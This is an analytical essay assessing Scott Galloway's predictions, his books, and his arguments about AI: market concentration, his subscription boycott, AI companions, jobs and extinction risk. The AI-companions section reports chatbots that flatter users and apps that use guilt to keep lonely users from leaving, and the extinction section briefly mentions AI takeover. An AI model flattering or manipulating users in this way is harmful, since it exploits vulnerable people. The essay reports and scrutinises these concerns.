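| WeWork will have to lay off 5,000 to 10,000 people within 60 days | Autumn 2019 | Too high. It laid off about 2,400 in November |

Galloway's admirers most often cite his prediction that Amazon would buy Whole Foods. It was a good prediction, though less bold than it now looks. Bloomberg had reported in April 2017 that Amazon had considered a bid the previous year, and an activist investor was already pressing Whole Foods to sell itself.

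Tesla is the more useful case because Galloway reasoned about it much as he did about WeWork. In both he saw a charismatic founder and a valuation far above what ordinary companies in the industry could command. This reasoning was right about WeWork, which had expensive leases and almost no technology, but wrong about Tesla, which was about to become consistently profitable.

Galloway forecast the WeWork layoffs in an interview with New York Magazine, which NYU Stern excerpted in *In a Q&A interview, Professor Scott Galloway shares his outlook*. WeWork did cut about two-thirds of its staff by early 2021, though not on the timeline he predicted.

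A handful of forecasts is too few to establish Galloway's success rate. People remember the striking hits and misses, so a fair count would need every forecast he has made, including the dull ones. Galloway has compared guessing which of his remarks will go viral to picking stocks. "You delude yourself into thinking you know what you're doing," he told Semafor in 2024.

### *Adrift* and the advice books

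Galloway's books after *The Four* are partly advice and partly social criticism. UChicago Graham, the University of Chicago's continuing-education school, reports that publishers have translated his books into 28 languages.

In *The Algebra of Happiness* (2019), Galloway advises readers to work very hard when young, but argues that close relationships matter more to a good life than success does. In *Post Corona* (2020), he predicted that the pandemic would speed up existing trends, above all the growth of the largest technology companies and the pressure on expensive universities. *The Algebra of Wealth* (2024), a guide to personal finance, advises readers to develop a talent that people will pay for, spend less than they earn, start investing early and diversify.

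In *Adrift* (2022), Galloway uses 100 charts to argue that the United States built a broad middle class after 1945 through public investment in education, research and infrastructure. From about 1980, in his account, tax cuts and growing deference to shareholders sent more of the gains to people who already owned assets. He says the young lost most because the price of a degree or a first home rose faster than their pay. His remedies include higher taxes on the wealthy, more university places and national service.

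One of his favourite figures comes from a 2017 study by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues, who estimated that 92% of Americans born in 1940 had a higher household income at about 30 than their parents had at that age, after inflation. For those born in 1984, the share was 50%. Galloway often goes further, saying that 30-year-olds are doing worse than their parents did for the first time in American history. The study doesn't show that, since half of those born in 1984 were still ahead of their parents.

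Other evidence points to slower progress rather than decline. The economists Kevin Corinth and Jeff Larrimore found that millennials in their late thirties had a median household income, after taxes and government benefits, 18% higher than the previous generation had at that age, compared with a 27% gain for baby boomers. Federal Reserve surveys also show that the median wealth of households headed by someone under 35 more than doubled from a low base between 2019 and 2022, around the time *Adrift* came out. This evidence weakens Galloway's claim that the young are worse off overall more than it weakens his complaint about housing and tuition.

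### *Notes on Being a Man*

*Notes on Being a Man* (2025), which reached number one on the New York Times bestseller list, narrows the argument to young men. It is partly a memoir. Galloway's mother raised him largely on her own after his parents divorced, and he credits several older men with helping him. He concludes from this that a boy without a father at home needs other men to take an interest in him.

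More broadly, Galloway argues that boys fall behind girls in class and fewer of them finish college, while the factory jobs that once paid men without degrees have shrunk. In his view, many women want a partner who earns at least as much as they do, so men with poor prospects struggle to find one. Lonely men then spend more time on screens, and companies make money by keeping them there with social media, gambling, pornography and, lately, AI companions. Galloway wants men to protect, provide and procreate, which in practice means exercising, working outside the home, risking rejection and, later, mentoring boys.

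The figures behind this are uneven:

- **Income.** Chetty's study gives him some of his best support. The share of sons who earned more than their fathers had at the same age fell from 95% for those born in 1940 to 41% for those born in 1984.
- **College.** Galloway has warned that colleges would soon graduate two women for every man. The forecast goes back to Douglas Shapiro of the National Student Clearinghouse, who told the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that this would happen within a few years if the trend continued. It didn't. Women earn about 1.4 bachelor's degrees for every one that men earn, a large gap but a fairly stable one.
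- **Friendship.** About one man in seven has no close friend, according to a 2021 poll by the Survey Center on American Life, against 3% in 1990. But the share of women with no close friends rose just as steeply, from 2% to 10%, and the two polls used different methods.

He also points out that men die by suicide about four times as often as women. But the ratio was already about four to one in 1990, so it isn't evidence that men have lost ground since then.

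Reviewers disagreed mostly about whether the problem is specifically male. Brad Wilcox, a sociologist who writes in favour of marriage, praised the book in the Wall Street Journal for urging men to get offline and grow stronger, physically and emotionally. Steve Rose of the Guardian found that Galloway's solutions often amounted to maxims, some sensible and some "rather old-fashioned". Jessica Winter's New Yorker review, *What Did Men Do to Deserve This?*, was more sceptical. Expensive housing, insecure work and too much time on phones also affect young women, so it is not obvious why the remedy should be a code of masculinity.

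Galloway usually replies that empathy is not zero-sum, and that helping young men takes nothing away from women. He is right that a college could recruit more men without turning women away if it added places, as he proposes. The friendship figures fit his argument less well, because they suggest that a loneliness programme only for men would miss a lot of lonely people.

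## What does he say about artificial intelligence, and how well does it hold up?

Galloway's views on AI extend his earlier arguments about large technology companies and lonely young men. He does not oppose the technology, and he has a commercial interest in it because Section, the school he founded, sells AI training to large employers. His complaints are mostly about who profits from AI, what chatbots do to people without friends, and how AI companies talk about the technology's dangers.

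### The market's bet on AI

In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, a newsletter published on 18 September, Galloway (2026) described AI as another case of "a small number of players capturing staggering economic upside" while the public bears the risk. Economists call the underlying condition market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales, investment or stock-market value.

He had written that May, in Prof G Media's *Apocalypse No*, that ten companies made up 40% of the value of the S&P 500. Since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, AI-related shares had accounted for 76% of the index's return, 87% of its earnings growth and 90% of its growth in capital spending. If AI faltered, he wrote, the rest of the economy would fall into recession.

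The 40% figure is about right, and much more accurate than the 51% for seven companies that he gave Appleyard in 2021. The other three figures resemble estimates by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan. They are easy to misread because lists of AI-related shares usually include Microsoft and Amazon, which earn much of their profit from office software, shopping and ordinary cloud computing. The figures therefore show how much the market depends on companies that are investing in AI, but are weaker evidence of whether AI itself is making money.

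Some economists share his worry. Nersisyan and Wray (2026), in *Plutonomy—the AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis*, compare today's economy to the one that collapsed in 1929. Dollars & Sense's *September/October 2026* (2026) summarises their reasons as speculative finance, stagnant wages and AI hype. The media scholar Higdon (2026), in *The CEO and the Spy*, cites an estimate that AI accounted for a third of US growth in 2026. That estimate is too high if it counts imported chips in full, because GDP excludes imports.

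The other half of the claim, that the public gets the harms, is too sweeping. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares, so most of the stock-market gain goes to people who were already wealthy. But the public also gets cheap or free tools and, as Galloway says later in the same newsletter, better medicine.

Galloway's main example of a company that too much depends on is Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over a relationship with a customer whom US intelligence officials suspected of spying for China. In *Spy vs. AI*, Galloway (2026) called Nvidia the "linchpin" of AI and blamed its board, whose members had served for almost 15 years on average and had no significant national security experience. A week later, in *There Is No (Business) God*, Galloway (2026) argued that people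 now trust founders the way they once trusted priests, and said the board was not considering Huang's return.

Nvidia reinstated Huang three days after that. Galloway had reported the board's position correctly. Martin (2026) writes in *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* that its chair had ruled out a return that same week. The reversal looks like the deference Galloway was complaining about, but the board said it was satisfied with Huang's candour and that senior US officials had given it confidence that his return posed no national security risk. In *Scott Galloway Doesn't Understand the People He's Talking About*, published on the conservative site HotAir, Sexton (2026) objected that Galloway misreads what motivates technology billionaires.

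### Resist and Unsubscribe

Galloway tried to use the market's dependence on these companies to apply political pressure. He launched Resist and Unsubscribe in February 2026, after immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. The campaign asked people to cancel subscriptions to ten technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI, and to avoid eight others that he accused of helping the immigration agency. Technology share prices depend heavily on expected growth, so he reasoned that a small loss of subscribers could cause a much larger loss of market value. Chief executives would then have a reason to stand up to President Trump, who watches the markets closely.

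By 20 February he estimated that the campaign had cost the companies a quarter of a billion dollars in market value. Galloway (2026), in *The Algebra of Resistance*, and Stoller (2026), in *Your spend as a ‘weapon’*, between them give enough detail to reconstruct the sum:

1. The campaign's website had received about 1.5 million visits.
2. He assumed that 5% of visitors cancelled something, which makes 75,000 people.
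3. He assumed that each of them dropped two subscriptions worth $30 a month in total, or $27 million a year for the whole group.
4. He multiplied lost revenue by ten to get lost market value, about $270 million.

Only the first number is a measurement. The 5% is a guess based on how many visitors to online shops buy something, and the 1.5 million visits may have come from far fewer people. He also values cancellations inconsistently, at $500 a year per person in his estimate for visitors sent by NPR and about $350 for those sent by the comedian Chelsea Handler. Stoller noted that Fortune did not verify the total. Even if it is right, it is less than 0.003% of what the ten companies were worth. Galloway told her that staff were discussing the campaign in product meetings and the cafeteria, but that it had not reached their boards.

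In March he narrowed the campaign to OpenAI. According to Prof G Media's *The Resistance Comes for OpenAI*, each cancelled $20-a-month subscription takes $10,000 off the company's valuation. That figure assumes investors value OpenAI at more than 40 times its annual revenue. The same newsletter puts the multiple at 34, which would lower the loss to about $8,200, and calls that multiple "hallucinogenic". It's odd to measure the damage by a valuation he considers absurd.

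The newsletter also reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295%, but the rise followed news that OpenAI had accepted a Pentagon contract on terms its rival Anthropic had refused. It is therefore much better evidence that customers react to politics than that they were reacting to Galloway. According to Attack of the Fanboy, one of his videos did inspire the organisers of QuitGPT, a separate boycott. The site also quoted the sociologist Dana Fisher as saying that a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company but a large one can.

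In that video he argued that losing subscribers could shake the stock market and threaten a downturn, which might influence the president. This is hard to reconcile with his reason for not calling a labour strike, that he had no right to ask people to risk their jobs. A boycott big enough to cause a recession would put many people out of work without asking them.

### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Google Labs built something close to one based on Galloway, an avatar that drew on his books, newsletters and podcasts to answer questions in his manner. A former student instructor of his had proposed it, and no money changed hands. It avoided mental health advice and users under 18. In *Love Algorithmically*, Galloway (2025) wrote that he had it taken down on launch day, after six hours, because he feared that a young man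 might harm himself after relying on it.

Reports of teenagers who had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots had changed Galloway's mind. He argues that AI companions are harmful because they flatter their users and never need anything from them, whereas people learn to handle conflict by experiencing it. He told Bregel (2025), in *Why treating AI as a friend can be harmful*, that synthetic relationships lack struggle. Companies also earn more the longer users stay, so they have a reason to make leaving hard. By January 2026 the argument had become more dramatic, and *New Digital Opioid Crisis* (Mayim Bialik's Breakdown, 2026) summarised him as saying that these products were "hijacking young male brains".

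Experiments give a more mixed picture. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI companion, talk to a person or do something else, such as watch videos. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did. The random assignment makes this evidence of cause, but only for short-term effects, while Galloway's claim is about social skills over months or years. De Freitas also led the research Galloway cites on apps that use guilt to stop users saying goodbye, so a product that relieves loneliness can also manipulate its lonely users.

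Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial in 2025, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. This association fits Galloway's argument, but it can't show that companions pull people away from their friends, because the researchers randomised only the type of chatbot and the topics of conversation. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

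His emphasis on young men is only partly justified, because many young women have tried AI companions too. In a survey for the Institute for Family Studies and Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, 31% of young men and 23% of young women said they had chatted with an AI made to act as a romantic partner.

Galloway has weaker evidence for his claim that therapy and companionship are the top use of generative AI. It comes from a Harvard Business Review ranking based largely on online forum posts, where people are more likely to write about emotional conversations than routine work. When OpenAI and academic economists classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages in 2025, only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection. The sample excluded companion apps, which by Galloway's count have hundreds of millions of users, so the share across all AI products is probably higher.

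His remedy is to bar everyone under 18 from AI companions. In November 2025, the month after he wrote, Character.AI, one of the largest companion companies, stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters. A proposed federal law, the GUARD Act, would ban companions for minors, while California's SB 243 requires companies to limit harmful content and direct users in crisis to help, according to *Synthetic companions, real risks* from the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM). AIBM compares companions to painkillers, which bring relief but can create dependence. It wants evidence that companions are safe for adolescents before companies release them widely.

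An age limit makes sense as a precaution, because a child could be seriously harmed and loses little by waiting a few years. But it would do nothing for the lonely men in their twenties who worry Galloway most. His own avatar was already closed to under-18s, and he still thought it was too dangerous to leave running.

### Jobs

Galloway is optimistic about AI's effect on employment. He expects AI, like earlier machines, to destroy some jobs but raise productivity and profits, which will fund new businesses that hire people. In Prof G Media's *Apocalypse No*, he says the important question is whether the disruption will come faster than the economy can adapt, and he considers three possible outcomes.

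In the first scenario, the AI bubble bursts and causes a recession, which people wrongly blame on automation. He borrows the economist Ernie Tedeschi's point that technology tends to eliminate jobs during downturns, as it did with travel agents after the dot-com crash. In the second, AI's benefits arrive gradually and demand grows as work gets cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Galloway's example is the electronic spreadsheet, which people expected to ruin accountants. He repeats a claim that the number of accountants quadrupled over 40 years, even after adjusting for population. That looks much too high. NPR's *Planet Money* calculated in 2015 that the United States had about 600,000 more accountants than in 1980 but about 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks.

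The third outcome, in which AI advances faster than the economy can adapt, matters most to the argument, and he barely addresses it. He says that social unrest usually comes from people who work and still go hungry, which may be true but has nothing to do with the speed of change. He then dismisses Silicon Valley's fear of a permanent underclass as "a consensual hallucination" and says that artificial general intelligence may never arrive. Unlike spreadsheets, which did one kind of task, a system that could learn most new tasks as quickly as people could would also compete for the new jobs he expects growth to create.

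Galloway was less relaxed in October 2025. A summary of The Prof G Pod's *How Does the End Begin?* (2025) lists massive white-collar job losses and a market crash as the two "ugly" ways the AI boom could end.

Labour market data have so far fit Galloway's forecast better than the pessimists'. Prof G Media's May newsletter described little hiring, few layoffs, and unemployment rates for technology workers and everyone else converging at around 4%. US technology employment had grown from 8.7 million in 2020 to 9.6 million in 2023 and had stayed flat since. Galloway argued that some well-known layoffs only reversed earlier hiring. Meta's cut of 10% of its staff, for example, would return it to its 2021 headcount. In Prof G Media's *A Live Conversation with Noah Smith and Scott Galloway*, the two discussed why the apocalypse "keeps failing to arrive".

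In the best-known opposing forecast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. National unemployment can stay low even when new graduates are struggling to find work. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford studied payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain part of that decline, but it is what one would expect to see if Amodei were right, and his forecast runs until 2030.

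Galloway replies that AI executives spread fear to attract capital. "Fear is the product," he writes. Executives do have that motive, but a self-serving forecast can still be right, and the same objection would apply to Galloway, who founded a school that sells AI training. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have also softened their language, which they would have had little reason to do if fear were simply good marketing. Newport reports in *Why Isn’t AI Taking Our Jobs* that Altman was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and that Amodei now expects AI to replace large parts of jobs instead of whole ones.

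### Extinction risk and regulation

Galloway takes warnings about human extinction more seriously than warnings about jobs, even though both often come from the same people. He wrote *Oppenheimer, Inc* amid public alarm about AI. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic after four months, calling AI an existential risk, and Amodei had published an essay urging the leading companies to slow down. President Trump rejected calls for greater oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026).

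Galloway wrote that he didn't know what was going on with AI. He relied on Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, who thinks it is crazy to be certain either that AI will take over or that everything will be fine. Galloway concluded that researchers widely see a "non-zero chance" of extinction in the near future, and that governments should regulate AI instead of letting companies continue at full speed.

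He is right that the belief is widespread. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate was a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, but the question was not about the near future. "Non-zero" is also too vague to settle much, since it could describe anything from a risk small enough to ignore to one that would justify stopping the industry.

His attack on the founders is less accurate. He wrote that they were "suddenly concerned" after becoming billionaires, and compared them to a Dr Frankenstein who begs for help while making more monsters. But in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In 2016, before Anthropic existed, Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents. Galloway had quoted Altman's 2023 warning to the Senate in his March newsletter, where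 he also praised Amodei for standing up for "humanity, safety, and the rule of law". A fairer criticism is that they have kept building AI while warning about its dangers for a decade.

The rule he asks for is vague. He describes the right path as regulation that would "mitigate the risks but reap the rewards", an aim nearly everyone shares. That leaves open who would inspect a model, what would count as too dangerous and who could stop a release. Amodei had already been more specific, calling for an agency that would license the most advanced models, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to Fortune (2026).

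Galloway compares AI to nuclear weapons, asking whether the country would have let Robert Oppenheimer raise venture capital in 1946 and sell bombs to Procter & Gamble. Congress dealt with that problem the same year by making the government the sole owner of the material used in bombs. If AI is really comparable, licensing seems too weak, but Galloway wants to keep the benefits of a commercial industry.

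Sepsis is his best example of those benefits. It is a runaway response to infection that kills about 350,000 Americans a year, and doctors can often treat it if they catch it early. He reports that an AI model helped the Cleveland Clinic cut its sepsis death rate by 41%, and calculates that the same model could save more than 140,000 lives a year nationally. That assumes the AI caused the whole improvement and that every other hospital could match it. A 2022 *Nature Medicine* study of another sepsis alert at five hospitals found deaths 18.7% lower among patients whose doctors responded to the alert within three hours. Applied just as crudely to the whole country, that reduction would save about 65,000 lives a year, which is still an enormous benefit.

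Technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) argued in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, published four days before Galloway's newsletter, that press attention to doomsday was hiding the deadlier problem that American regulators no longer function. He was writing about the panic in general, but his point is awkward for Galloway, whose preferred path depends on those regulators.
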